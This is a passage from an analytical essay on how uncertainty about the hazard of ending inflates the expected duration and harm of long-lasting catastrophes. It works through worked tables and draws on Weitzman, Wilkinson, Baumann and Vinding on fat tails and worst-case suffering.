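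One possible reason is that survival is evidence of a low hazard. In *Hazard and Survival*, Downey explains this with a question from an online forum about a tumour that has a 2% chance per year of becoming malignant. If every such tumour has a 2% risk, the patient learns nothing about the risk from a year without malignancy. But if half of patients have a risk of 1% and half a risk of 3%, the probability of being in the low-risk group rises from 50% to 50.5% after one good year, because 99% of that group and 97% of the other have one. The estimated risk for the following year falls slightly, to 1.99%, because the patient knows more about which kind of tumour it is, even though the tumour hasn't changed.

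The hazards in the two-rate version are much further apart, so survival eventually becomes much stronger evidence for the low-hazard case. The odds on that case start at 1 to 9 and grow by a factor of e^(0.0199t) over t years.

| Years the catastrophe has lasted | Chance of lasting this long | Probability of the low-hazard case | Expected further duration in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 1,045 |
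| 50 | 43% | 23% | 2,349 |
| 100 | 22% | 45% | 4,511 |
| 200 | 11% | 86% | 8,568 |
| 300 | 9.9% | 98% | 9,776 |

The probabilities in the third column are Weitzman's weights w_j(t). With a known constant hazard, the last column would be the same in every row. Here, a catastrophe that has lasted 200 years has more than eight times the expected remaining duration of a new one. After ten years, though, the probability of the low-hazard case is still only 12%.

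The same effect appears in batches of engineering components. If each component has a constant failure rate but the rates differ, the failure rate of the batch falls over time because "the weaker subpopulations are dying out first" (Finkelstein and Cha, 2025). This can outweigh ageing. *Heterogeneity in populations and the paradoxes of survival*, the paper quoted here, describes a batch whose overall failure rate rises at first and then falls, even though its components become more likely to fail as they get older. A bad outcome that has already lasted a long time may therefore be expected to last longer still, even if outcomes of its kind tend to become more likely to end as they age.

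None of this justifies a higher probability for the low-hazard case before the catastrophe has begun. Using 45% in advance would assume a century of survival that hasn't happened. The original expectation already allows for what people might learn later. The first 100 years contribute 49 years to the expected duration, since the catastrophe may end during them. There is a 22% chance that it lasts longer than that, in which case it continues for another 4,511 years on average. The total is 49 + 0.2208 × 4,511 = 1,045 years, the same as before.

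### Outcomes found in progress

An observer who comes across an outcome at a random moment has a different reason to expect a long one, which statisticians call length-biased sampling. Third Bit's *The Inspector's Paradox* (2026) describes a passenger who arrives at a bus stop at a random time. Long gaps between buses take up more of the day than short ones, so the passenger is more likely to arrive during a long gap. For the same reason, the average class size that students experience is larger than the average the university reports.

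The bias appears even if all gaps follow the same distribution. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare considers events that arrive at a constant rate λ. The average gap between them is 1/λ, but the average gap around an arbitrary moment, such as noon, is 2/λ. If a catastrophe has a known hazard of 0.02 per year, one found in progress at a random moment lasts 100 years on average, with 50 years behind it and 50 to come. *Inspection Paradox and Limiting Mean Excess Time*, lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, proves the general rule that the gap around a given moment is at least as likely as an ordinary gap to exceed any given length. Rauwolf and Kamps (2023), in *Quantifying the Inspection Paradox with Random Time*, illustrate the effect with eruptions of two geysers in Yellowstone.

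Suppose that, in the two-rate version, catastrophes begin at a steady rate over a very long history, nine with the high hazard for every one with the low hazard. By Little's law, 1,000 low-hazard catastrophes are then under way for every 45 high-hazard ones. People in one of these catastrophes who don't know when it began should put the probability of a low hazard at 1,000/1,045, or 96%.

If observers then learned that the outcome began 100 years ago, they should lower their probability of a low hazard from 96% to 45%, the figure in the table. Starting from 96% and treating the 100 years as additional evidence would give more than 99%, which is wrong because the 96% already reflects that long outcomes are more likely to be in progress. Observers who don't know the outcome's age are as confident of a low hazard as they would be if they knew the outcome had lasted 266 years.

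### Counting duration twice

The low-hazard case accounts for 96% of the expected duration of a catastrophe that has not begun. The probability that a catastrophe found in progress at a random moment has a low hazard is also 96%, but the probability that a catastrophe will have a low hazard if it begins is 10%.

Confusing these leads to a serious error. Someone might reason that nearly all the years of catastrophe lie in the low-hazard case, conclude that they should plan for that case with a weight of 96%, and calculate

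0.957 × 10,000 + 0.043 × 50 ≈ 9,570 years.

This counts duration twice, once in getting the 96% and again in multiplying by 10,000. It would raise the expected disvalue from 10.45 to 95.7. It weights each hazard by 1/λ² instead of 1/λ, so the error grows as the low hazard falls.

The figure of 9,570 years is instead the average time remaining for an outcome found in progress at a random moment. For gaps of average length μ and variance σ², Third Bit gives the average length of the gap around a random moment as μ + σ²/μ, and the average wait for its end as half of that. In the two-rate version, μ is 1,045 years and σ² is about 18.9 million, so the average length of the gap around a random moment is 19,143 years and the average remaining length is about 9,570.

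The figure of 1,045 years applies when people are deciding how much to spend on preventing a possible catastrophe. If a catastrophe is already under way and they don't know its age, the figure for deciding how much to spend on ending it is 9,570 years. That calculation also leaves out the probability of 0.0001, because the catastrophe has already begun.

### If lasting catastrophes are milder

So far the catastrophe has had a severity of 100 at either hazard. But the features that make an outcome last could also affect how bad it is. An extremely cruel regime might provoke a revolt within decades, while a merely oppressive one might last for millennia.

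Suppose that the severity is 100 if the hazard is 0.02 but only 10 if it is 0.0001. The expected disvalue is then

0.0001 × (0.9 × 100 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 × 10,000) = 1.45,

and the common harm ranks higher again. The low-hazard case still accounts for 69% of the catastrophe's expected disvalue, so it still dominates, but the total is too small. The ranking changes at a severity of 15.5 in the low-hazard case.

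Multiplying the average severity by the expected duration would hide this. The average severity is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91, so this method gives an expected disvalue of 0.0001 × 91 × 1,045, or about 9.5, more than six times the correct figure. The product of two averages equals the average of the product only if severity and duration are uncorrelated. If longer-lasting catastrophes are more severe, the method gives too low a figure. With a severity of 1,000 in the low-hazard case, the catastrophe's correct expected disvalue is about 100.

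Weitzman's model relies on a similar assumption, that uncertainty about a project's payoff is uncorrelated with the state of the world. He says in a footnote that dropping it would complicate the mathematics without changing his basic point. That is true for the very distant future, which his point concerns, because almost any catastrophe that has lasted 1,000 years has the low hazard, whatever its severity. But a ranking depends on the total harm over all years, so a correlation between severity and hazard can reverse it.

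The hazard may also be correlated with the chance that the catastrophe begins. The 90% and 10% are probabilities given that it has begun. We might have general evidence that a tenth of possible futures are stable enough to give the catastrophe a hazard of 0.0001, but it may also be less likely to begin in those futures. If it is ten times less likely to begin in them than in others, and its overall probability is still 0.0001, the low-hazard case has a probability of only 1.1% once the catastrophe has begun. The expected duration is then about 159 years, the expected disvalue is 1.59, and the common harm again ranks higher.

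The low-hazard case may apply to both harms. If there is a 10% chance that both would have a hazard of 0.0001, the common harm's expected duration rises from 10 to 1,009 years and its expected disvalue rises from 2 to about 202, far above the catastrophe's 10.45.

### What can be changed

A claim that low-hazard cases deserve extra weight may also be about where to direct effort. Weitzman thought climate policy should lean towards what would be best in the scenario with the lowest rate, because that scenario contributes most to expected net benefits.

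The same reasoning applies to the catastrophe if its severity is 100 in both cases. A reform that reduced the probability of the low-hazard case from 10% to 9% would cut the expected duration by about 100 years and the expected disvalue by almost 1, as much as halving the probability of the common harm. A rescue plan that ended the catastrophe immediately, but worked only if the hazard was 0.02, would save at most 45 of the 1,045 expected years, or 0.45 units of disvalue. Although the catastrophe ranks higher than the common harm, halving the common harm's probability would do more than twice as much good as the rescue plan.

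Such a plan may be the only kind available once the catastrophe has begun. A hazard of 0.0001 could mean that people have not yet tried to end the outcome, in which case a modest effort might raise the hazard a great deal. It could also mean that every attempt is likely to fail. The low hazard would then be a reason to prevent the catastrophe, or to make sure beforehand that people could still end it, but it would give little reason to prepare for ending it later.

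## Infinite expected durations and the limits that remove them

In the two-rate version, the catastrophe has only two possible hazards, and the lower one caps its expected duration at 10,000 years. Someone who knows little about the catastrophe may have no reason to pick just two values. Suppose they consider every hazard between 0 and 0.04 a year equally likely. The expected duration is then infinite, even though the average hazard is 0.02 a year. The catastrophe is still certain to end eventually, because there is no chance that the hazard is exactly zero.

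To see why, divide the range into bands:

| Hazard per year | Probability | Average duration within the band | Years added to the expected duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 to 0.04 | 90% | 64 years | 58 |
| 0.0004 to 0.004 | 9% | 640 years | 58 |
| 0.00004 to 0.0004 | 0.9% | 6,400 years | 58 |

Each band is a tenth as probable as the one above it, but catastrophes in it last ten times as long, so every band adds the same 58 years. The table could continue forever, because there is always a smaller hazard that is still above zero, so the total has no limit. The St. Petersburg game works the same way, since each prize is half as likely as the one before it and twice as large.

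In Pascal's wager, one possible outcome has infinite value. Here every possible outcome has finite disvalue and only the average is infinite, but the effect on the ranking is the same.

### How much probability lies near zero

Whether the expected duration is finite depends on how quickly the probability thins out towards a hazard of zero. The gamma distribution, a common way to describe uncertainty about a rate, makes this easy to vary. It has a mean m and a shape k, and its density at λ is proportional to

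λ^(k−1) e^(−kλ/m).

A larger k concentrates the probability around the mean, since the standard deviation is m/√k. When λ is close to zero, e^(−kλ/m) is almost 1, so the density varies as λ^(k−1). If k is 2, the density falls linearly to zero as λ does. If k is 1, the density is positive at zero, as it was for the bands above. If k is below 1, the density rises without limit as λ approaches zero.

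Averaging 1/λ over this distribution gives

expected duration = k / (m(k − 1))

if k is above 1, and infinity if k is 1 or less. Averaging the survival curves e^(−λt) gives

probability of lasting beyond t years = (1 + mt/k)^(−k).

Durations with this survival curve follow a Lomax distribution. It has a heavy tail, meaning very long durations are far more likely than with any single known hazard. Sozou's hyperbola is the Lomax curve for k = 1.

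The next table applies these formulas to the catastrophe, with an average hazard of 0.02 in every row.

| Shape k | Median duration in years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Expected duration in years | Expected disvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard known exactly | 35 | about 1 in 500 million | 50 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 41 | 0.8% | 100 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 44 | 1.8% | 150 | 1.5 |
| 4/3 | 45 | 2.5% | 200 | 2 |
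| 1.1 | 48 | 3.9% | 550 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 50 | 4.8% | infinite | infinite |

The catastrophe and the common harm rank equally at k = 4/3. Two people could agree on the average hazard, and almost agree on the median duration, yet rank the harms differently because one uses k = 1.5 and the other k = 1.1. Their dispute would be hard to settle with evidence. Even the difference between a finite and an infinite expected duration corresponds to a small difference in belief. The probability that the hazard is below 0.0001 is 0.3% at k = 1.1, where the expectation is finite, and 0.8% at k = 0.9, where it is infinite.

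The expected remaining length of a Lomax duration grows with its age. After t years it is (k/m + t)/(k − 1). With k = 2 and m = 0.02, a new catastrophe has 100 years to go on average, and one that has lasted 300 years has 400. Lindy's law is the observation that the expected future life of nonperishable things, such as technologies, increases with their age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signs of alien technology might last, shows conversely that if expected future life is proportional to age, lifetimes follow a power law that falls steeply enough for the mean to be finite. Lindy's law in this form therefore doesn't support an infinite expected duration.

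If the expected duration is infinite at the start, watching the catastrophe continue won't make it finite, because survival for t years lowers the mean of the gamma distribution but leaves k unchanged. But if an earlier catastrophe with the same unknown hazard ended, Bayes' rule raises k by 1. Starting from k = 1 and m = 0.02, one predecessor that ended after 50 years would reduce the expected duration from infinity to 100 years. This works only if the two catastrophes share a hazard, and people who doubt that can't be sure of the lower figure.

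### Weitzman's infinite climate damage

Learning may not make expectations finite in climate economics either. Weitzman argued that uncertainty about a climate model's basic parameters gives its predictions fat tails even after people have learned from the data. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting* (Weitzman 2011) combined such a tail with an uncertain discount rate. A loss of one unit a year, discounted at a constant rate ρ, has a present value of 1/ρ, just as an outcome with hazard λ has an expected duration of 1/λ. Weitzman's ρ is the rate of pure time preference, which discounts future welfare only because it comes later. He put it somewhere between zero and roughly 1% a year, and added that "nobody really knows".

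The yearly loss in his model grows over time. It is proportional to the square of the warming, and he subtracts it from welfare instead of scaling welfare down by a percentage, so greater future wealth doesn't reduce it. The eventual warming after a doubling of carbon dioxide is about 1.2°C divided by 1 − f, where f measures how strongly warming reinforces itself. With f at 0.65, this is a little over 3°C, and with f at 0.95 it is 24°C. Because f could be arbitrarily close to 1, the expected square of the eventual warming is infinite. The expected square of the warming at any given date is still finite, because the highest temperatures take the longest to arrive.

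Weitzman claims that the expected discounted damage is infinite if ρ can be arbitrarily close to zero. He assumes only that the probability density of ρ is zero at ρ = 0 and rises linearly from there. He doesn't assume any chance that ρ is exactly zero.

His proof doesn't establish this. It shows that the expression he integrates grows without limit as ρ approaches 0 and f approaches 1, but such an expression can still have a finite integral. A density that rises in a straight line from zero is like the gamma distribution with k = 2, for which the average of 1/λ is finite. In his model, the expected damage in year t eventually grows like the logarithm of t. With a straight-line density, the average discount factor shrinks like 1/t², so the product of the two has a finite sum over all years. If the density is positive at zero, the average discount factor shrinks only like 1/t and the sum is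 infinite, so his conclusion does follow for people with such a density.

He said openly that he had "reverse engineered" the model to get this result, and he wanted readers to take infinity to mean some "uncomfortably big number". He also listed ways to remove the infinity, including a horizon of at most 200 years and a discount rate of at least 0.001. He thought these only move the problem, because the finite answer then depends heavily on limits that nobody has a good reason to choose.

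### When good outcomes have infinite expectations too

A catastrophe with infinite expected disvalue still ranks as worse than any finite harm. If extremely good outcomes are also possible, there may be no expected value to compare. Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), argues that the future as a whole has no expected value, even if every possible future has a finite value.

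His model describes a distant future in which life exists in separate clusters, perhaps in different galaxies. As the universe expands, the clusters eventually drift so far apart that events in one can't affect another. In a given period, each cluster has some chance of dying out and at least as large a chance of founding a new cluster. The value of the future is the number of years each cluster exists, added up across all clusters, multiplied by the average value of such a year, which may be positive or negative.

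Suppose there is one cluster at first and both rates are 0.02 a year. By a standard result for such processes, the chance that any cluster is left after t years is 1/(1 + 0.02t), which is again the Lomax curve for k = 1. Life is certain to die out, but the expected time until it does is infinite. So an infinite expected duration doesn't require uncertainty about hazards. Every cluster has a known hazard of 0.02 a year, but if the clusters happen to multiply, it takes many separate disasters to end them all.

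If life in the clusters could only be bad, the expected disvalue would be infinite. Since it could be good or bad, the expected value is again infinity minus infinity, which is undefined, even if good futures are more likely than bad ones. A 1% chance that the cluster model is right is enough to make the overall expected value undefined, even if the other 99% goes to less extreme models. Wilkinson gives the example of choosing between two breakfast cereals with no known difference in their effects on the future. Expected value can't rank the cereals as equally good, and it can't rank saving a child's life above doing nothing.

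He considers this absurd and looks for a rule that agrees with expected value wherever expected value gives an answer. Wilkinson's 2022 working paper under the same title proposes one called Invariant Value Theory. To compare two acts, the rule orders the possible outcomes of each from worst to best and subtracts one act's outcome from the other's at each rank. It then leaves out a small fraction of the ranks at both ends, averages the remaining differences, and takes the limit of that average as the omitted fraction shrinks to zero. If one act saves a child and the acts are otherwise alike, the difference at every rank is the value of the child's life, so the average is also that value.

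The theory would help less with the catastrophe, which has only bad outcomes. It does imply that halving the catastrophe's probability is an improvement, which expected disvalue can't show when the total is infinite both before and after the reduction. But it still ranks the catastrophe as worse than the common harm, because the average difference between them grows without limit as the omitted fraction shrinks.

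### Horizons and background hazards

We can remove the infinity without changing the decision rule if there is a limit on how long the catastrophe can last. One option is to assume a horizon, which means believing that something will certainly have stopped the outcome by a fixed date, H years after it begins. Another is to add a background hazard, b, to the rate at which the outcome would otherwise end. This represents the belief that outside causes, such as an asteroid impact, could stop the outcome in any year, however well protected it is from everything else. Whatever the distribution of λ, the expected duration can't exceed H with a horizon or 1/b with a background hazard.

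Even a small background hazard matters, because nothing can survive a constant yearly risk forever. According to *Survival Strategies* (2008), anything with a chance of lasting forever must therefore eliminate every constant risk and face only risks that keep declining.

In the two-rate version, a horizon changes the expected duration to

0.9 × 50 × (1 − e^(−0.02H)) + 0.1 × 10,000 × (1 − e^(−0.0001H)).

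With a horizon of 1,000 years, the expected duration is 45 + 95 = 140 years, compared with 1,045 without a horizon. The expected disvalue of the catastrophe falls from 10.45 to 1.40, so the common harm ranks higher again. Almost all of the reduction comes from the low-hazard case, which now contributes 95 years instead of 1,000. The two harms would rank equally at a horizon of about 1,700 years.

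With a background hazard instead, the expected duration is

0.9 / (0.02 + b) + 0.1 / (0.0001 + b).

This equals 200 years if b is about 0.0005, so an outside event that happens about once in 1,900 years and ends the catastrophe would reduce its expected disvalue to that of the common harm. The common harm is too short for such an event to matter much. Even a background hazard of 0.001 would shorten its expected duration from 10 years to only 9.9.

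Even if the background hazard is uncertain and possibly close to zero, the expected duration can be finite if the causes that could end the catastrophe are independent. Suppose two such causes each have a hazard equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.02. The total hazard again averages 0.02, but the expected duration is only 69 years, because the total is close to zero only if both hazards are. If the same fact determined both hazards, so that they were always equal, the expected duration would be infinite. One such fact might be how well a regime can defend itself against threats of every kind.

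### A thin spread or a lump at zero

People who say that a catastrophe might never end can mean different things. Some have no idea how low its hazard of ending is, so they spread their probability over all the low values, but they still believe that something would end it eventually. Others believe there is some chance, say 0.1%, that nothing could ever end it, which puts a lump of probability at a hazard of exactly zero.

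Both beliefs can make the expected duration infinite when there is no limit, but they lead to very different expected durations when there is a horizon. The middle columns of the table show the expected duration for two spreads with an average hazard of 0.02, and the last column shows how much a 0.1% lump would add.

| Horizon in years | Hazard uniform between 0 and 0.04 | Gamma distribution with k = 0.5 | Added by a 0.1% chance of zero hazard |
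|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 107 | 270 | 1 |
| 1 million | 279 | 9,950 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | 452 | 316,000 | 1 million |

With the uniform spread, the expected duration grows with the logarithm of the horizon, so making the horizon a thousand times longer adds only 173 years. The catastrophe and the common harm have equal expected disvalue at a horizon of about 42,000 years. The catastrophe's expected disvalue is 2.8 with a horizon of a million years and 4.5 with a billion, so it ranks above the common harm in both cases. Weitzman's complaint about arbitrary limits therefore matters little for hazards spread like this, unless the plausible horizons lie on both sides of 42,000 years.

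His case is stronger if the probability is concentrated near zero. With k = 0.5, the expected duration grows roughly with the square root of the horizon, while with a lump it grows in direct proportion to the horizon. At a horizon of a billion years, the 0.1% lump adds 10,000 units of expected disvalue, more than 2,000 times the contribution of the uniform spread. The answer then depends almost entirely on the size of the lump and the horizon, so anyone who relies on it needs evidence for both.

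If the horizon is short, it hardly matters whether the expected duration would otherwise be infinite. Without a horizon, a gamma distribution gives a finite expected duration when k = 1.1 and an infinite one when k = 0.9. With a horizon of 1,000 years, the expected durations are 141 and 166 years, respectively.

The two beliefs also give different chances of a very long catastrophe. Under the uniform spread, the chance that the catastrophe lasts at least t years is about 25/t for large t, or 1 in 40 million for a billion years. With the lump, the chance never falls below 0.1%. Someone who started with both beliefs and found the catastrophe still going after 25,000 years should think there is a 50% chance that it will never end.

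A catastrophe can also have a chance of lasting forever even if its hazard never reaches zero. If its hazard starts at 0.02 and falls by 1% a year, the hazards of all future years add up to about 2. The chance that it never ends is then e^(−2), or about 14%. The hazard might fall this way for a regime that got steadily better at preventing revolts. Any constant background hazard would reduce the chance of lasting forever to zero.

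The cluster model raises the same issue. A critic might say that some physical event could destroy every cluster at once. If such events have a known rate b (the background hazard), and clusters die out and multiply at equal rates, then the expected number of cluster-years starting from a single cluster is 1/b, which is finite. (If clusters multiply faster than they die out, the expected number is finite only if b exceeds the difference between the two rates.) Wilkinson replies that such an event may be physically impossible and that we should give this possibility some probability. That means giving some probability to a background hazard of exactly zero, which makes the expected number of cluster-years infinite again, however small that probability is.

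Not ruling this out is reasonable, but it is a belief about the laws of physics, and not knowing how often such events occur doesn't support it. Without the lump, the expected number of cluster-years at equal rates is the average of 1/b, which is finite if the probability falls fast enough near zero. A horizon would make the number finite even with the lump. Wilkinson doubts that the heat death of the universe, its state of maximum disorder, marks a real dividing line, because the universe will approach that state but never quite reach it.

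## How much expected disvalue lies in the worst cases

A time horizon or a background hazard keeps the catastrophe's expected duration finite, but a few very long runs may still account for most of it. Tobias Baumann's *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* defines expected suffering as an integral over possible futures and asks whether a few extreme outcomes account for most of it. His "extreme outcome dominance hypothesis" is that they do. He argues that if the hypothesis is true, it is worth studying specific worst-case scenarios and how to prevent them, and that otherwise people who want to reduce suffering should look for strategies that work in many scenarios.

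To make the hypothesis precise, Baumann ranks possible futures by how much suffering they contain and calculates what share of the total expected suffering comes from the worst 1%, 5% or 10%. The hypothesis could then mean that the worst 1% accounts for more than half, or that the worst 5% accounts for more than 80%, though he admits such thresholds are arbitrary.

Baumann also suggests using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is the average absolute difference between two independent draws, divided by twice the mean (Fontanari, Taleb and Cirillo, 2017, *Gini estimation under infinite variance*). It is 0 if all outcomes are equally bad and approaches 1 if a tiny fraction of them accounts for nearly all the disvalue. With a known hazard of 0.02 per year, two runs of the catastrophe differ in length by 50 years on average, and the mean length is also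 50 years, so the Gini coefficient is 0.5. It is the same for any known constant hazard. Baumann counts 0.75 or more as support for the hypothesis and notes that estimates for global income lie between 0.61 and 0.68.

He finds that high Gini coefficients are unusual among common distributions but do occur. A Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a large value x falls as x^(−a), has a Gini coefficient of 1/(2a − 1) if the index a is above 1. This is 0.83 at a = 1.1 and 0.5 at a = 1.5. A lognormal distribution arises when many independent factors multiply together. Its Gini coefficient rises with σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, from 0.52 at σ = 1 to 0.84 at σ = 2.

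Baumann thinks a lognormal distribution is a plausible model of future suffering, because the amount of suffering may depend on several factors multiplied together, such as how far the people in power cooperate and what they value. His tests of how concentrated expected suffering is in the worst outcomes can give conflicting results for this distribution. At σ = 2, the Gini coefficient is well above 0.75, but the worst 1% of outcomes accounts for only 37% of expected suffering and the worst 5% for 64%. The worst 1% accounts for half only once σ reaches about 2.3.

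### Wars, disasters and crime

Baumann's best evidence comes from wars. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. For the 51 largest, the probability density of x battle deaths falls as x^(−1.53). The chance of exceeding x therefore falls as x^(−0.53), so the Pareto index in Baumann's formula is 0.53. Using 1.53 instead would give a Gini coefficient of 0.49, which would make war deaths look no more concentrated than durations with a known hazard. At an index of 1 or less, the mean is infinite and the formula doesn't apply. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) cites several studies with density exponents of 1.5 to 1.7, which correspond to indices of 0.5 to 0.7.

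The mean can't be infinite, because no war can kill more people than there are. This ceiling keeps the mean finite, as a horizon does for durations. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, one of Baumann's sources, built it into their analysis of 565 conflicts since the first century. For conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people, after scaling to today's population, they estimated a true mean of 37 million deaths, compared with an average of 18 million in the historical record. Their estimate is higher because it accounts for possible wars worse than any that have happened.

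Recorded wars already differ greatly in severity. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives 16.6 million battle deaths for the Second World War and a median of 7,900 for the 95 interstate wars since 1823. The less deadly half of these wars therefore killed at most 380,000 soldiers in total, about 2% of the battle deaths in the Second World War.

Across civil and interstate wars, duration accounts for only 15% of the variation in deaths. A conflict in Ethiopia had killed about 650 people in 25 years, while the Chinese civil war killed more than a million in the four years from 1946. Clauset and colleagues conclude that the largest wars grow so large because the fighting intensifies. The war data are good evidence that the worst cases can account for most of the total harm, but they don't show that long-lasting cases do.

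Baumann's other examples are weaker. Researchers often model damage from natural disasters with heavy-tailed distributions, but he observes that people give little attention to conceivable extremes, such as an earthquake that kills half the population. He finds it unclear whether the worst crimes do most of the harm, and notes that police forces devote a large part, but not all, of their resources to them. The attention people give a danger also depends on what they can do about it, so it is weak evidence of where the harm lies.

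He considers several reasons to expect future suffering to be more concentrated than in these examples. Most futures probably contain very little suffering compared with what is physically possible, so the worst could be far worse than the rest. Specific mechanisms, such as large-scale threats, could also produce extreme suffering, though he thinks it very unlikely that anyone will carry out such threats. However, he doubts that any one present-day source of suffering clearly dominates, since industrial fishing and insect farming may be comparable to factory farming, the most obvious candidate. He ends with the moderate view that a significant fraction of resources should go to the worst cases and the rest to other outcomes.

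### The longest runs

The same measures apply to durations. With a known hazard λ, the longest fraction q of runs are those that last more than ln(1/q)/λ years. A run that has reached this age lasts another 1/λ years on average, so these runs supply a share of

q × (1 + ln(1/q))

of the expected duration, whatever λ is. For the longest 1%, this is 5.6%. At a hazard of 0.02, these are the runs that last more than 230 years, and they average 280.

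If the hazard is uncertain and follows a gamma distribution of shape k, the same steps give

q × [k(q^(−1/k) − 1) + 1],

and the Gini coefficient is k/(2k − 1). Neither depends on the average hazard.

| Belief about the hazard | Share from longest 1% | Share from longest 5% | Share from longest 10% | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 5.6% | 20% | 33% | 0.50 |
| Gamma, k = 2 | 19% | 40% | 53% | 0.67 |
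| Gamma, k = 1.5 | 32% | 53% | 65% | 0.75 |
| Gamma, k = 1.1 | 72% | 83% | 88% | 0.92 |
| Two-rate version | 32% | 81% | 96% | 0.92 |

The shares are higher because uncertainty about the hazard produces a heavy tail. In the two-rate version, the longest 1% of runs would supply 5.6% of the total if only one hazard were possible, whichever it was, but they supply 32% when both are possible. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, prove more generally that the top share in a combined population is at least the average of the top shares in its parts, weighted by each part's contribution to the total.

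The last two rows have the same Gini coefficient but very different shares from the longest 1%. At k = 1.1, more of the expected duration comes from very rare, very long catastrophes. In the two-rate version, nearly all of it comes from the tenth of catastrophes with the low hazard, and it is spread more evenly within that tenth. By Baumann's tests, the two-rate version supports the hypothesis on the 5% measure and the Gini coefficient but not on the 1% measure.

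Historical records probably understate this concentration, because samples tend to miss the rarest and longest runs. For a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.1, the top 1% accounts for 66% of the total. Taleb and Douady found that the measured share averaged 41% in samples of 1,000 and was still only 61% in samples of 100 million. Fontanari and colleagues report a similar error for the Gini coefficient, which averaged 0.71 in samples of 1,000 when the true value was 0.83.

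How concentrated the durations are doesn't determine whether the catastrophe or the common harm ranks higher. At k = 1.5 and an average hazard of 0.02, the Gini coefficient reaches Baumann's threshold, but the common harm ranks higher. The catastrophe ranks far higher with a known hazard of 0.0001, even though the durations are then much less concentrated.

### Actual and expected suffering

Baumann distinguishes the suffering that actually occurs from the suffering we should expect given some state of the world. The actual amount may vary enormously just because nobody knows how large the universe is, but he thinks this variation matters less for deciding what to do. He prefers to compare possible states of the world at some future time, which might differ in how powerful different values are, and to ask how much suffering we would expect from each, given our remaining uncertainty.

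The distinction matters a lot for durations. When a catastrophe with a known hazard of ending begins, every run has the same expected duration, and only luck makes some last longer. The longest 1% of runs account for 5.6% of the actual years, but nobody could have identified them in advance.

In the two-rate version, the share of expected disvalue in the worst cases depends on whether people can recognise a low hazard when the catastrophe begins. If they can't, all new catastrophes look equally bad. If they can, the 10% of catastrophes with the low hazard supply 96% of the expected duration. The worst 1% by expected duration then supply 9.6% of the total, whereas the 1% that actually last longest supply 32% of the years. People can only direct effort at differences they can see in time, so evidence about what makes a hazard low is more useful for directing effort than a long list of past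 durations.

Baumann links to a related argument in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Uncertainty smooths out differences in impact*. Suppose one project seems likely to spare a billion beings from suffering and another only a thousand. If there is a 10% chance that the second would also spare a billion, its expected impact is about 100 million, so the difference shrinks from a factor of a million to a factor of ten. One objection is that the larger project might instead have a small chance of an enormous impact, which would increase the difference. The post replies that this works only for someone who is certain that the other project couldn't have the same impact.

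The two-rate version makes this assumption, since it allows only the catastrophe to have a low hazard. A 0.42% chance that the common harm also has a hazard of 0.0001 would make the two rank equally, so anyone who ranks the catastrophe higher must be more than 99.5% confident that the common harm doesn't have such a low hazard. According to the post, its own argument fails where we have good reason to be confident of a difference, as we may when the common harm is a short illness.

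### One future in 10,000

Baumann's hypothesis is about whole futures, most of which contain no catastrophe. In the running example, the catastrophe occurs in one future in 10,000. If its hazard is known to be 0.02, the total expected disvalue is 2.5, and the catastrophe accounts for 0.5 of this, or 20%. In the two-rate version, the total is 12.45 and the catastrophe accounts for 84% of it. The low-hazard case alone, which occurs in one future in 100,000, accounts for 80% of the total.

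Baumann's measure also includes the worst runs of the common harm. If the two harms occur independently, the worst 1% of futures accounts for about 36% of total expected disvalue when the hazard is known to be 0.02, and 87% in the two-rate version. The hypothesis therefore fails his 1% test with the known hazard but easily passes it in the two-rate version, although the catastrophe's probability and severity are the same in both.

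This casts doubt on one of his reasons for moderation, which is that it is unclear whether expected suffering varies by more than six orders of magnitude between states of the world. The difference here is only five orders of magnitude, since a low-hazard catastrophe causes a million units of disvalue on average and the common harm causes 10. The catastrophe still dominates because a low-hazard run is 100,000 times as bad as the common harm but only 20,000 times less likely. A wide range of outcomes makes dominance possible, but it occurs only if the probabilities fall more slowly than the disvalue rises.

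The top-ranked harm must supply more than half of the total when there are only two harms, but it may supply less when there are more. If there were ten common harms like the one in the example, the total in the two-rate version would be 30.45. The catastrophe would still rank far above each of them but would supply only 34% of the total.

### Many sources in one tail

Magnus Vinding's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, examines whether a fat-tailed distribution of future suffering implies a narrow set of priorities. Vinding accepts that the mildest scenarios deserve less attention if future suffering is highly concentrated, but he denies that most of it must then come from "a few rare scenarios". The richest 1% of Americans held 35% of the country's wealth in 2007, but they were about three million people who made their money in many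 different industries. In a standard collection of American English texts, 135 words, or 0.27% of the vocabulary, account for half of all the words used. Similarly, 135 kinds of catastrophe could be a tiny fraction of all possible kinds, but someone trying to prevent them all would not have a narrow focus.

The catastrophe in the running example could be a group of this kind. Suppose it consists of 100 different catastrophes, each with a probability of one in a million and the two possible hazards of the two-rate version. Together they still account for 84% of the total expected disvalue, but each has an expected disvalue of only about 0.1, one-nineteenth of the common harm's. Preventing any one of them would do less good than reducing the probability of the common harm by a tenth. Making all 100 a tenth less likely would do ten times as much good as preventing one. Whether "the catastrophe"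 outranks the common harm therefore depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. We can settle this by comparing what particular measures would achieve.

Vinding also argues that a broad strategy can reduce more suffering than one aimed at the top few percent of outcomes, even if it is less effective against those cases. For example, building a movement of people concerned about future suffering could help against many sources at once. How much more effective a narrow measure would have to be depends on the catastrophe's share of the total disvalue. In the two-rate version, a broad measure that made both harms 10% less likely would prevent 1.245 units of disvalue. A measure against the catastrophe alone would match it by making the catastrophe 12% less likely. With a known hazard of 0.02, the narrow measure would need to make the catastrophe 50% less likely.

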